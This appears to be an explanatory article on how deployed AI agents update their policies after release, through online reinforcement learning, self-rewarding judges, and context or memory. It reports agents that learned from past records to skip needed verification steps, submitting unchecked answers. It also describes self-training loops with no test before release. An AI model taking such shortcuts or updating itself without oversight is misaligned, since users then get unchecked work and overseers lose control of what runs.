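# How deployed AI agents update their own policies: fine-tuning, self-rewarding and reinforcement learning after release

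## What it means for a deployed agent to change its own policy

An AI agent is a program that works towards a goal by acting, observing the result and acting again. Most current agents are built around a large language model, which is a neural network that produces text. Software around the model turns some of that text into actions, such as running a command, editing a file or sending a message. Usually the developer trains the model, releases it and doesn't change it until the next version, so nothing that happens while the agent is in use alters the network.

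Some agents continue training after release. Their developers, or automated systems the developers set up, collect records of the agents' work and use them to adjust the network, so that the agents do not keep repeating the same mistakes. Researchers call this continual learning, test-time training, online reinforcement learning or self-evolution, terms with overlapping but not identical meanings.

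### The basic terms

Take a coding assistant that proposes edits to a programmer's files. The programmer keeps some of the edits and deletes others.

The assistant's policy is the rule by which it chooses its next action. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses it to mean the model being trained. For a language model, the rule gives the probability of each possible output, given what the model has seen. Those probabilities depend on the weights, which are the numbers inside the network that change during training but not during ordinary use. They also depend on the context, which is the text the model receives when it acts, including instructions, the open file, the programmer's request and notes from earlier sessions.

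*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) represents the policy as π_θ(· | c), the probabilities from a model with weights θ in context c. Experience can therefore affect later behaviour through either c or θ. Suppose the programmer dislikes long functions. A note saying so in the context will change the assistant's edits, and so will training on a few hundred long functions that the programmer deleted. The note changes only the network's input, whereas training changes its weights, so the preference persists without the note. Only the training changes the policy in the sense used here.

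Training does not have to change every weight. Developers often freeze the original network and train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that they can later swap or remove. The usual kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that LoRA typically matches full training while updating less than 1% of the parameters. An adapter also lets an agent specialise in one company's code without changing the base model for everyone else.

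A trajectory is the record of one attempt at a task. For the coding assistant it might hold the request, the files it opened, its first edit, the error from a test run and its second edit. A reward is a number for how good an action or a whole attempt was. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025), give a simple example for Tab, the autocomplete model in the code editor Cursor: 0.75 when the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 when the user rejects it, and 0 when the model shows nothing. With these numbers a suggestion pays on average only if its chance of acceptance is above one in four. (The reward that Cursor really uses is more complicated, and takes account of the size of the suggestion.)

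A checkpoint is a saved version of the weights, which the developer can test, release or restore. Each checkpoint is a slightly different policy, so it matters which one produced a given piece of training data. On-policy data comes from the current policy, and off-policy data comes from an earlier or different one. If users react to Monday's checkpoint, their reactions are on-policy for the first update. After that update the same reactions are off-policy, and the standard method of improving a policy from its own rewards is no longer exact. Cursor's Tab team addressed this by working quickly, taking 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint to users and collect the data for the next step.

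### Two loops

In the inner loop, an agent works on a task with fixed weights. A coding agent, for example, may run the tests, read the error message, try another fix and succeed. Its weights don't change, so unless something saves a note, it carries nothing it learned into the next task. The outer loop is slower, and uses data from many attempts to change the weights.

Nie, Daull and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs*, draw much the same contrast between an "agent loop" within one task and a "learning loop" across tasks, although their learning loop changes prompts and code, not weights. *Meta-TTL* (2026) treats the slower loop as a policy too, a function that takes the history of past attempts and returns a new acting policy by changing either its weights or its prompt. Terminology varies between papers. In *Recursive self-improvement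 of AI research agents* (2026), the "inner loop" is an agent that edits a codebase to raise a score, and the "outer loop" is a second agent that rewrites the first one's code.

### The outer loop in six steps

Cursor's coding agent, Composer, is a full example. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani et al., 2026) describes the following cycle.

1. Act. The current checkpoint serves real users. One cycle covers billions of tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes.
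2. Record. Software in the editor logs what the users did in response to the model's work.
3. Score. The system converts those reactions into rewards. An open-source imitation of the Tab loop, which RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes, has a very plain rule: if the user presses the Tab key the suggestion counts as accepted, and if ten seconds pass or the user makes some other edit it counts as rejected.
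4. Update. A training program works out how to change the weights so that actions with high reward become more probable. The result is a new checkpoint.
5. Test. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through its evaluation suites, because an update can make a model worse in ways that nobody expected.
6. Release. If the tests show no significant regression, the new checkpoint replaces the old one, and users' reactions to it start the next cycle.

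The whole cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. Cursor also ran an A/B test, giving different users different versions at the same time. The rate at which Composer 1.5's edits persisted in the codebase rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These gains are small, and Jackson and colleagues describe the training signal as so noisy that progress shows only with large batches.

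Research systems leave out testing more readily than any other step. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that stores live trajectories, trains an adapter on them in the background and loads the adapter into the running model. *One Rollout Is All You Get* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents SOLO, a method for agents that operate websites and phone apps through the screen. SOLO can update an adapter after a single task and use the result on the next one. Neither published algorithm includes a check between the update and its release. Omitting the check is tolerable on a benchmark, where a bad update lowers the score by a few points, but much less so when the agent is working in someone's email account.

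This kind of learning supplements ordinary training. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two earlier phases, continued pretraining and then large-scale reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning for coding models mostly takes place in simulated coding environments, and the Composer team adds live data because a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it.

A company can also learn from its users without training on their reactions. In *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), Microsoft's engineers trained their model on a yes-or-no reward from another language model, then tested it on users in A/B experiments. They used user behaviour to judge and revise the model, whereas Cursor's loop uses it as the reward.

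### Three degrees of self-improvement

"The agent improves itself" can describe very different arrangements, depending on who runs the outer loop.

In the first degree, the developer changes the policy. Cursor's engineers choose which user reactions to log, write the reward, pick the tests and fix the reward when it goes wrong. Composer changes its own policy only in the sense that its behaviour produces the training data.

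In the second degree, the loop runs automatically and the model supplies its own reward. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this. After each action, a judge model reads what came next, such as the user's reply or a tool's output, and scores the action +1, −1 or 0 several times. The majority score becomes the reward. A repeated question from the user counts against the action, and a passing test counts in its favour. Serving, judging and training run as separate processes, so the agent can keep answering during training. In tests with simulated users from different professions, the model adapted to a user's preferences within about ten sessions.

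SOLO learns from even less, with no user feedback and only a judge model's assessment of the agent's screens and actions. It still raised success rates by three to six percentage points over the same agent with frozen weights. On one set of recurring web tasks, the rate rose from 20.8% to 25.8%. In both systems, the judge is separate from the policy. The pure form of the second degree is self-rewarding, where one model does the work and also grades it.

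In the third degree, the agent itself decides to train. The coding assistant would detect a run of failures with one software library, write practice problems about it and start a training job. So far, this exists mostly as definitions and early prototypes. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) allows for a "meta-level skill", a stored routine that edits the agent's own configuration or triggers a weight update when the agent calls it. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) describes medical agents that would generate their own training data and update instructions, subject to checks such as compliance with clinical guidelines.

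Some robots can already update their own policies in a limited way. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) reviews robots in which a high-level model monitors task execution, picks out useful segments and organises the training of the policy that controls the robot's movements. The high-level model does not train itself.

Published work is mostly at the lower end. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) sorts 1,250 papers by who or what validates an improvement: a person who reviews each change, an automatic signal with people auditing the outcomes and controlling release, or nobody outside the system. Nearly all the papers belong to the second group, as does Cursor's loop. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) calls full autonomy "an aspirational goal rather than the current norm".

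An agent can update its policy without changing how it learns. *Vision in the Era of Agents* (2026) reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for agents that revise their own updater, for instance by retraining the evaluator whose scores guide the next update. An agent that started all its own training runs would not qualify if the training procedure stayed fixed.

### Where the surveys draw the line

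The surveys agree that an agent is more than its model and can improve without any change to the weights, but they disagree about how to divide an agent into parts.

Ren and colleagues divide the agent most cleanly, into the model's weights and a scaffold of prompts, memory, tools and control logic, which other writers call a harness. Changes to the weights are slower, more stable and harder to reverse than changes to the scaffold. Either kind counts as self-improvement only if it lasts beyond the current task, which rules out the inner loop. *Rethinking Continual Experience Internalization for Self-Evolving LLM Agents* (2026) makes the same distinction, using the terms "policy-level" and "component-level". Gao and colleagues divide the agent into four parts that can change: model, context, tools and architecture.

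Jiang and colleagues classify updates differently, separating adaptation of the agent from adaptation of its tools. They count an external memory as a tool, so their scheme groups a rewritten prompt with a weight update but puts a new memory entry in the other category. Chen and colleagues sort partly by timing, separating improvement in deployment from improvement in a training phase. Weight updates occur in both categories, and a loop like Cursor's, which runs a training phase every few hours on data from deployment, has features of both.

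*A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) gives the strictest definition, which covers only loops that run without human input, use fresh data, make lasting changes and repeat. Composer would not qualify because its loop involves human input. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) is at the permissive end. Its account of self-improvement ranges from agents that only correct themselves in words to self-sustaining training that needs no human labels.

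The definition affects what a claim about "self-evolving agents" covers. Gao and colleagues list 24 representative methods and mark only two as changing the model's policy. Most of the evidence on self-evolving agents therefore concerns prompts, memories and tools, and little of it covers the effects of changing the model's weights.

### Before release and after

A developer who trains a model before release controls nearly everything about the training setting. Wang and colleagues point out in their account of SOLO that much of this control disappears once the agent works for real users.

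| | Training before release | Learning in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Resets | The environment can start afresh after every attempt | A sent email stays sent |
| Repeated attempts | Many tries at the same task | Usually one try per request |
| Known answers | Tests or labelled solutions | Often only the user's reaction, or a model's guess |
| Mistakes | Harmless, apart from the computing cost | They land in somebody's real work |
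| Model to test | One fixed checkpoint | A model that may change again after the test |

The right-hand column describes the hard case, and some real deployments are easier. A good test suite in a code repository provides something close to known answers, and a developer who releases updates in steps, as Cursor does, has a fixed checkpoint to test at each step.

Experiments on learning in deployment also often give the agent more help than a live assistant would get. Mirtaheri and colleagues score their agent on each task before it learns from that task, much as in real use, but they give it sixteen parallel attempts in fresh sessions and grade every attempt. The SOLO experiments allow only one attempt at a time and hide the grader from the learner, but they run through the tasks three times. They also reset the web environment between rounds and the phone environment before every task.

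## Deciding whether to keep learning, and whether in the weights or the context

A developer who releases an agent can freeze it, retrain it from time to time, or let it keep learning. Freezing is the simplest choice because people use the same model that passed the tests. If the agent keeps learning, the developer must also choose whether to store what it learns in the weights, the context, or both.

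### Freeze, retrain or keep learning

In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue that many deployed agents should never stop learning. In the usual practice, which they call "train-then-fix", the developer trains a policy, freezes it at release and trains again once it has become noticeably worse. Their argument covers "measurable deployment", where the world is too complex for the agent to find the best policy with its memory, computing power and time, and a reward signal still reaches it after release. A coding assistant whose users accept or reject its suggestions meets both conditions, but a checkers program that already plays perfectly does not, since learning cannot improve it.

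Abel and colleagues define a problem as one of continual reinforcement learning if the best agents for it never stop learning. "Best" means best among the policies that the agent can reach. If the agent can reach a perfect policy, it can find it and stop learning. Otherwise, every policy it might settle on will do badly in some situations, and the rewards contain information about which ones.

Behdin and colleagues list four ways in which an agent's world changes after release:

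- The agent's own actions change it. A recommendation system that keeps suggesting one kind of content changes what its users want.
- It changes for outside reasons, such as the seasons, worn hardware, market shifts or new regulations.
- The goals change, for instance when the operator's priorities shift or it updates its safety rules.
- Situations turn up that training did not cover, including rare and very costly ones.

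A reward signal helps with some of the four more than others. If a company's priorities change and nobody updates the reward, an agent that keeps learning will only get better at the old goal.

Behdin and colleagues give practitioners three questions for deciding whether a system should keep learning. Does the system still receive evaluative signals after release? Does its performance fall if nobody intervenes? Is periodic retraining costly, slow or insufficient? If all three answers are yes, they conclude, a system with a fixed policy performs worse than it could. For many systems, at least one answer will be no. For example, an assistant for a codebase that hardly changes may receive plenty of feedback but not get worse without intervention.

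Companies already retrain their deployed models, and Behdin and colleagues largely accept that this counts as adaptation, since their definition includes periodic retraining as a legitimate learning rule. The remaining dispute is over who triggers retraining. Usually people decide, often after performance has dropped below some threshold, and they can respond only to problems they know about. An agent that decided for itself when to retrain could update earlier and in ways its developers had not thought of. Behdin and colleagues expect this to matter most where human knowledge is limited, as in exploring other planets, or where performance has no ceiling, as in stock trading.

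This reply is not very strong for ordinary software, because the more often a developer retrains, the less performance the agent loses between rounds. Cursor Tab, one of the paper's main success stories, relies on engineers running an update loop every couple of hours. It therefore supports frequent updating but doesn't show that the agent should decide when to update. Lyft's ride-matching system, another of the paper's cases, does update itself from live results. In the paper's simulation of a pendulum whose joint slowly rusts, a fixed policy fails as friction builds up, while a continual learner keeps the pendulum under control. This is evidence against freezing the policy, but it gives little evidence on how continual learning compares with frequent retraining.

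Behdin and colleagues also respond to the worry that a fixed policy is safer because its developer can test it exhaustively. They argue that the world changes around a fixed policy, so it either degrades unsafely or needs people to step in. That is true, but a developer who freezes the policy at least knows that the test results describe the model now running. For policies that keep learning, they recommend constant monitoring and a fallback policy in case the learner misbehaves.

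They leave open whether an agent could learn continually in its context alone. They accept that this could count as learning, but doubt that a limited context window gives an agent enough room to explore and to work out which of its past actions led to success.

### Comparing context and weights directly

Mirtaheri and colleagues, at Apple and the University of California, San Diego, compared learning in the weights with learning in the context in November 2026. They tested one small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 109 tasks in four environments: 22 issues from the code repository of xarray (a Python library), 21 tasks with file and other apps, 22 measurement tasks in a simulated laboratory, and 44 faulty queries on a financial database. The tasks in each environment share a hidden structure, such as the code's layout or the database's conventions, that an agent can discover and reuse.

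The agent worked through the tasks one at a time, in five different orders. Its attempts at each task were scored before it learned from them, so the score measures how much earlier tasks help with a new one.

To learn in context, the agent received complete records of its past attempts, up to about 76,000 tokens. The experimenters tried four rules for what to keep. Two kept only successful attempts, and two also kept failures. When space ran out, the agent either dropped its oldest records or stopped adding new ones. To learn in weights, the agent trained an adapter with either GRPO or SDPO. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, compares several attempts at the same task and makes the better ones more likely. SDPO, a form of self-distillation, trains the model to act without a hint as it would with one.

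The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded. "Context" is the rule with the best overall mean. It kept successful attempts until the space was full.

| | Code repository | Apps | Laboratory | Database | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, no memory | 13.4 | 57.7 | 15.6 | 28.5 | 28.8 |
| SDPO alone | 16.8 | 44.8 | 19.2 | 27.8 | 27.1 |
| GRPO alone | 21.8 | 61.3 | 31.8 | 33.1 | 37.0 |
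| Context alone | 33.4 | 78.2 | 53.2 | 32.7 | 49.4 |
| Context and GRPO | 37.6 | 74.5 | 58.1 | 36.3 | 51.6 |

Learning in the context improved the agent far more than training the weights did. GRPO raised the mean under all four rules, by 1.1 to 6.3 percentage points, and helped most with the rule that had done worst without it. With the best rule, adding GRPO made the agent slightly worse on the app tasks. SDPO raised the mean under two rules and lowered it under the other two, so training the weights as well does not always help.

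On the database, GRPO alone did about as well as context alone. That environment had twice as many tasks as the others, and by the end the context held records of fewer than half the earlier ones. But a few records can be enough if they cover what the tasks have in common. In the code repository, the window held only three to six of the 21 earlier tasks, yet the best rule for that environment nearly tripled the success rate, to 39.4%.

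### Fewer lookups, but also fewer checks

Mirtaheri and colleagues then examined how the agents' behavior changed. With past attempts in context, the agents searched the code less, surveyed the laboratory less and almost stopped consulting the app documentation. They finished more tasks and took fewer steps, but they also began to skip steps they still needed. On the database, they increasingly submitted a corrected query without running any query first.

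An agent can save steps by looking up a database's layout once and remembering it, which is safe because the layout is the same from task to task. Skipping the check on a query's answer also saves steps, but it isn't safe, because each new query could return a wrong answer.

When the experimenters added GRPO to the context, the agent still made few lookups but resumed its checks. In one task, it had to split a $119 electricity bill four ways and request a share from each of three roommates. In a sample attempt, the agent with context alone requested $31.25 from each and submitted at once. The agent with both requested the correct $29.75 and read the requests back before submitting. It succeeded in all 16 attempts, compared with 10 of 16 for the agent with context alone.

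A plausible explanation is that the agent tends to copy shortcuts from past records, while GRPO makes a shortcut less likely whenever attempts that take it score worse than attempts that don't. Mirtaheri and colleagues suggest this but did not test it by forcing or forbidding checks. Checks also don't always help. On one database task, the agents that queried first failed as often as the one that didn't, because the grader required the rows in an order that the instructions never mentioned.

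The main limitation of these results is that they compare context and weights when practice is plentiful, and the balance may differ when it is scarce. GRPO received 32 graded attempts at each task, in two rounds of 16. Live use usually allows only one attempt, which would leave GRPO nothing to compare. The context rules also benefited, because they could pick one success from many attempts. In the code repository, where the frozen model succeeded about one time in seven, a single attempt per task would often have left no success to keep. Fallah and colleagues found that weight updates beat context when they tested their CLaaS service on an adversarial instruction-following task.

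### The kind of change matters

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) compared eight methods on another small model, Qwen3-8B, and found that none was best overall. The results also show that a model can lose what it has learned even when its weights don't change. One of the methods, GEPA, leaves the weights alone and repeatedly rewrites the system prompt, keeping the versions that score best. It quickly raised the model's score on financial questions by almost 40%. After the next stage, on biology, nearly all of that gain was gone because GEPA had optimised the prompt for the new subject.

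In another test, the methods had to learn facts that had changed in Wikipedia from one month to the next. GEPA learned the changed facts best, but the model's score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26 (on a scale from 0 to 1). GRPO learned less and did not show this trade-off, but it failed on a noisier task, predicting whether a share price would rise in the month after a company's annual report. When rewards depend mostly on luck, reinforcement learning strengthens wrong answers along with right ones. Any agent that learns from users' reactions could face the same problem, although these methods trained on prepared data rather than an agent's live experience.

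Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Fast and Slow*, support updating both the weights and the context. They trained a model on three tasks in sequence, and adapting the prompt and the weights together beat every version of reinforcement learning alone, including one that kept replaying old examples. All versions remembered an early task about equally well, so the combined method's advantage came from learning new tasks better.

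### How good is plain memory?

Mirtaheri and colleagues replayed raw records without summarising or searching them. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) found little sign that purpose-built memory systems do better. Its benchmark, CL-Bench, has six domains, including software engineering, disease forecasting and poker. In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with deliberately obscure table and column names, and scores higher the fewer queries it needs. Halfway through, the database's structure changes, so some of what the agent has learned becomes false.

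A strong model can score well on such tasks without learning anything, so Asawa and colleagues run each system twice, with and without its accumulated experience. The normalised gain is

gain = (average reward with experience − average reward without) / (maximum reward − average reward without).

If a system averages 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, and the maximum score is 1, its gain is 25%, because it improved by 0.15 out of a possible 0.60.

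The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history left in the context, achieved almost exactly that, 25.4%. With GPT-5.4, plain history gained 20.1% at a cost of $18 per run, while ACE, a system that maintains a written playbook of lessons, gained 8.6% at $63. Mem0, which extracts memories and retrieves the most relevant ones, gained 20.2% with the same model, practically the same as plain history. Its total reward was lower, but the margins of error overlap. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, a notepad that the model kept for itself gained slightly more than plain history. Plain history is therefore hard to beat, though it is not always the best choice.

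Even the best systems on CL-Bench missed most of the possible gain. They often kept early wrong conclusions after feedback had contradicted them. Asawa and colleagues did not test any method that updates weights, so the benchmark does not yet show whether training would do better.

### Reinforcement learning without training

The strongest argument against updating weights is that some methods provide some of the benefits of training while the model stays frozen. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe one such method, JitRL, in *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning*. When the model chooses an action, JitRL adjusts how likely it is to pick each option, using a memory of how similar choices turned out.

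After each attempt, a language model scores every step for its contribution to the result. JitRL stores the situation, the action and the return, which is the sum of that step's score and the later ones, with later scores counting for less. When the agent next has to act, JitRL finds similar situations in memory and averages their returns, which gives V, the usual value of being in such a situation. It also averages the returns of each candidate action separately, which gives Q. The difference, A = Q − V, is the action's advantage: how much better than usual it has turned out. JitRL then changes the model's score z for each action to

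z′ = z + βA,

where β sets how strongly experience counts. (An action with no history sometimes gets a small bonus, so that the agent tries new things.)

In one example, the agent had to find customer reviews on a shop's administration site. The frozen model scored the "Catalog" menu at 0.90 and "Marketing" at 0.70. The agent had learned from experience that the reviews were under "Marketing", and the adjusted scores were 0.40 for "Catalog" and 1.40 for "Marketing". Li and colleagues prove that this formula is the exact solution to a standard reinforcement learning problem: maximize the expected advantage minus a penalty for departing from the original policy. The proof takes the advantages as given, so if the scoring model rates the steps wrongly, the adjusted scores will reflect that error.

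In the headline result, JitRL completed 60% of a set of web tasks, against 46% for WebRL, which trains the weights. But the two systems used different base models. In fairer tests with the same model, the winner depended on the setting. When both learned on the fly, with five attempts per task, JitRL led 33.0% to 27.3%. When both first learned from a separate set of training tasks, WebRL led 46.1% to 40.9%, but it cost about $9,900, compared with $200 for JitRL. On the text adventure *Zork I*, a carefully tuned version of GRPO came close to JitRL with the same model, but needed 3,200 games compared with JitRL's 50.

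This suggests that training is worthwhile when a developer has a lot of practice data and can afford the computing, and that memory makes better use of scarce experience. Unlike training, JitRL is also limited to re-ranking actions that the frozen model proposes.

### Learning from verdicts and corrections

Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, tested a simpler method with feedback closer to what a business collects. Their agent attempted 97 customer-service tasks for a simulated bank, four times each. After every conversation, it wrote a short rule of the form "when this happens, do that" into a searchable external memory. In one condition, the only feedback was whether it had succeeded. In another, it also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure.

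Mistral Large, an open-weight model, succeeded in 6.4% of conversations without memory, even though it could search the bank's policy documents. Verdicts alone raised its success rate to 10.3%, and corrections raised it to 17.0%. Corrections also raised the success rate of a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5, from 24.8% to 39.7%. The agent learned fewer lessons from verdicts, but they were more durable. After a success, it succeeded again on the next try 88% of the time when it had learned from verdicts, compared with 65% when it had learned from corrections.

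The memories also worked when swapped between the two models. Mistral Large reached 28.9% with the rules Sonnet had collected, well above its score with its own. A company that replaces its model can therefore keep its written rules, which is a practical advantage over training, because an adapter fits only the model it was trained with.

The experiment was favourable to memory. The feedback was always correct, each condition ran only once, and Tablan and colleagues work for the company that makes the memory system. More importantly, the gains came almost entirely from repeated cases, and the method did little for new ones. When the agent first met the later tasks, its memory already held lessons from most of the earlier ones, yet it succeeded on first attempts about as often as it did without memory. Mirtaheri and colleagues, by contrast, found that experience did carry over to unseen tasks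 in their environments, probably because those tasks shared much more structure.

### Making the choice

For most developers, context or external memory is the better place to start. It works from the first few tasks, needs no access to the weights and has performed well in most direct comparisons. Weight updates are worth considering when the agent can practise repeatedly against a reliable grader, or when it has learned bad habits from its own history.

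A long history in the context makes every request more expensive, although an agent that remembers its environment may need fewer steps. Training the weights costs more at the start but takes up no context.

A lesson is much easier to undo when it is stored as text. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes how coding tools such as Cursor, Cline and Aider keep an agent's rules in files that developers revise as a project changes. A developer can delete one bad rule and leave the rest. Training blends many lessons together in the weights, so the practical remedy for a bad one is to remove the whole adapter or restore an earlier checkpoint.

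Combining learning in the weights with learning in the context makes this harder. Mirtaheri and colleagues took agents that had learned both ways and removed their memories. The adapter alone still beat the original model on three of the four environments, but did worse than it on the fourth, the app tasks. The adapter had been trained with those memories in context, so a developer who deletes them should test the agent again.

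| Choice | Number of tasks | Context cost | Access to weights | Need to undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | Few or unrelated tasks, or no feedback worth trusting | None added | Not needed | Nothing to undo |
| Retrain from time to time | Many tasks that change slowly | None added | Needed at each retraining | Restore the previous checkpoint |
| Learn in context or memory | Useful from the first few, if tasks recur or share structure | Grows with the history, unless the agent retrieves only what it needs | Not needed | Delete or edit a single entry |
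| Learn in weights | Many tasks, with repeated graded practice | None added, but training is expensive | Needed throughout | Remove the adapter or restore a checkpoint, losing good lessons with bad |
| Learn in both | Many related tasks and a reliable grader | The cost of the history plus the cost of training | Needed throughout | Hardest: removing one part can spoil the other |

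## Turning everyday use into a training signal

A developer who updates an agent's weights after release needs training data. Everyday use produces plenty, but rarely with correct answers included. The logs record what the agent did and what happened next, and the developer has to infer from those results how well the agent acted.

### Scores and corrections

| Source of feedback | Examples | Main weakness |
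|---|---|---|
| Explicit ratings | A thumbs-up, or a choice between two answers | Asking for them interrupts people |
| Implicit behaviour | The user accepts a suggestion, deletes it, or asks the same question again | People also do these things for reasons unrelated to the agent |
| Results from the environment | A test passes, or a command returns an error | Available only where a program can check the work |
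| Written corrections | A message explaining what the agent left out | Many messages contain none |

Wang and colleagues, whose OpenClaw-RL system trains agents while people use them, distinguish evaluative signals, which indicate how good an action was, from directive signals, which indicate how it should have been different. "Thanks, looks good" is purely evaluative, but "you should have checked the file first" also names the missing step. A failed test is evaluative, and an error message that points to a particular line is also directive.

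The term "evaluative feedback" is older than language-model agents. The survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) uses it to mean a number that a human trainer gives while watching an agent attempt a task.

Evaluative signals are more common because a judge model can score almost any turn, but they reduce the whole turn to one number. Directive signals can guide every word of the output, but they need a usable correction from the user or the environment. OpenClaw-RL's judge first decides whether a message contains such a correction, because hints extracted from other messages would be poor and destabilise training.

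*Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) compared evaluative and directive signals by training a small model on logs from Jingyan, an agent on the Chinese shopping site JD.com. The evaluative signal came from purchases, with a larger reward the higher the model ranked the product that the customer had bought. The directive signal came from customers' next messages. In about two-thirds of the 8,249 cases, the customer added a requirement that the agent could have inferred, while explicit criticism made up only 8%.

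Training on purchases raised the share of sessions in which the bought product came first from 27% to 41%, but the share of complaints the model's answers resolved rose only from 55% to 57%. Training on customers' messages mainly improved complaint resolution, which rose to 60%, while the bought product came first in 28% of sessions. After training on purchases and then on messages, the bought product came first in 42% of sessions and the model's answers resolved 60% of complaints.

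The second measure is weaker than the first because it relies on another model to assess the new answer. In one published example, a customer wanted clothes that would arrive the same day, but the original agent listed sets due the next day. The retrained model recommended sets from two of the same brands and described them as suitable for same-day delivery. The judge model marked the complaint as resolved, though nothing in the example confirms that the clothes could have arrived in time.

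### Cursor Tab

Cursor Tab learns from a purely evaluative signal. The model runs whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, and handles over 400 million requests a day. For many requests, the best response is to show nothing, because a wrong suggestion is distracting and there may be no way to know what the programmer will do next.

One solution is a separate filter. In a 2022 analysis cited by Jackson and colleagues, Parth Thakkar found that GitHub Copilot used one. The filter calculated a score from 11 features, including the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and blocked any suggestion that scored below 15%. Cursor's engineers wanted the Tab model itself to learn when not to make a suggestion, so they built that decision into the reward.

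Under the simplified reward of 0.75 for acceptance, −0.25 for rejection and 0 for silence, a suggestion that the user will accept with probability p has an expected reward of

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

This is positive exactly when p is above 25%. The same method works for any threshold t, with a reward of 1 − t for acceptance and −t for rejection:

(1 − t)p − t(1 − p) = p − t.

A threshold of 15% would need rewards of 0.85 for an accepted suggestion and −0.15 for a rejected one. Only the ratio matters, so 3 and −1 give the same threshold as 0.75 and −0.25. Choosing the threshold therefore means deciding how many rejected suggestions one accepted suggestion should offset. At 25%, it offsets three. If rejections had no penalty, the model would maximize its reward by making a suggestion every time.

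The model never has to output p. But training it this way, with a policy gradient method, requires some randomness. If the model always showed nothing in some situation, it would collect no data on what the user would have accepted there, so training couldn't correct a mistake.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its accept rate was 28% higher. Assuming that people used the editor as much as before, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). For example, if users had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions from the old model, they would now see 79, accept about 30 and reject about 49 instead of 70.

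A filter that removed only suggestions users would have rejected could do almost the same. If it removed 21 of every 100, the accept rate would rise by 27%, even though the remaining suggestions were no better. So the published figures don't show whether Tab learned to write better code or mainly learned when to show nothing. They also don't measure whether programmers kept the accepted code or worked faster. Because they compare two released models, they don't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of any other changes.

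RLinf's open-source imitation had too few real users, so it used a language model to judge in their place. A model with 1.5 billion parameters improved from 4.5 to 6.9 on the judge's ten-point scale, overtaking a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family. This gain is large, but it does not settle the matter, because the scores came from a language model rather than real users.

Cursor (2026) announced on 14 August that SpaceX had acquired it, and Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, reported on 30 November that the product was now called Grok Build. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026), the company rewrote the window where users manage agents, but the code editor and third-party models still work. Neither the acquisition announcement nor the Chinese report mentions Tab, so the training loop may have changed since Cursor's engineers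 described it in 2025.

### Learning from the next message

Users of a chat assistant respond to an answer by writing another message, not by pressing a key to accept it. That message may contain a complaint or a new requirement. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on such messages, an approach they call Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction (RLHI). They presented the work at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026.

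One study used GPT-4o to classify users' messages in WildChat, a collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. About 27% of the messages opened a conversation and 40% made a new request. Another 27% repeated a request with feedback, and 5% repeated one without adding anything. Only 1.25% expressed satisfaction. After the fifth turn, 83% of messages were repeated requests with feedback.

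The first RLHI method, user-guided rewrites, uses those attempts. Suppose someone asks about a city's economy and then asks for statistics. The model rewrites its first answer using the follow-up message as context. A reward model, a network trained to score answers, discards the rewrite if it scores lower than the original. Otherwise, training makes the model more likely to answer the first question with the rewrite and less likely to answer it with the original. The aim is for the model to include statistics without being asked.

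Not every user wants statistics, so the training context also includes a "persona", a written summary of the user's preferences from earlier conversations. The second method, user-based rewards, uses the persona for requests that received no feedback. The model writes 64 answers, a reward model scores them given the persona, and training favours the highest-scoring answer over the lowest-scoring one.

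Jin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, and tested it on conversations from 100 users. They held back each user's last five conversations, and OpenAI's o3 compared the trained model's answers with ChatGPT's originals. The table shows how often o3 preferred the trained model's answer overall.

| Training | Preferred to ChatGPT's answer |
|---|---|
| None | 32.5% |
| Rewrites made without the user's feedback | 46.3% |
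| Rewrites guided by the user's feedback | 52.0% |
| Rewards that ignore the user's history | 47.9% |
| Rewards based on the user's history | 51.3% |

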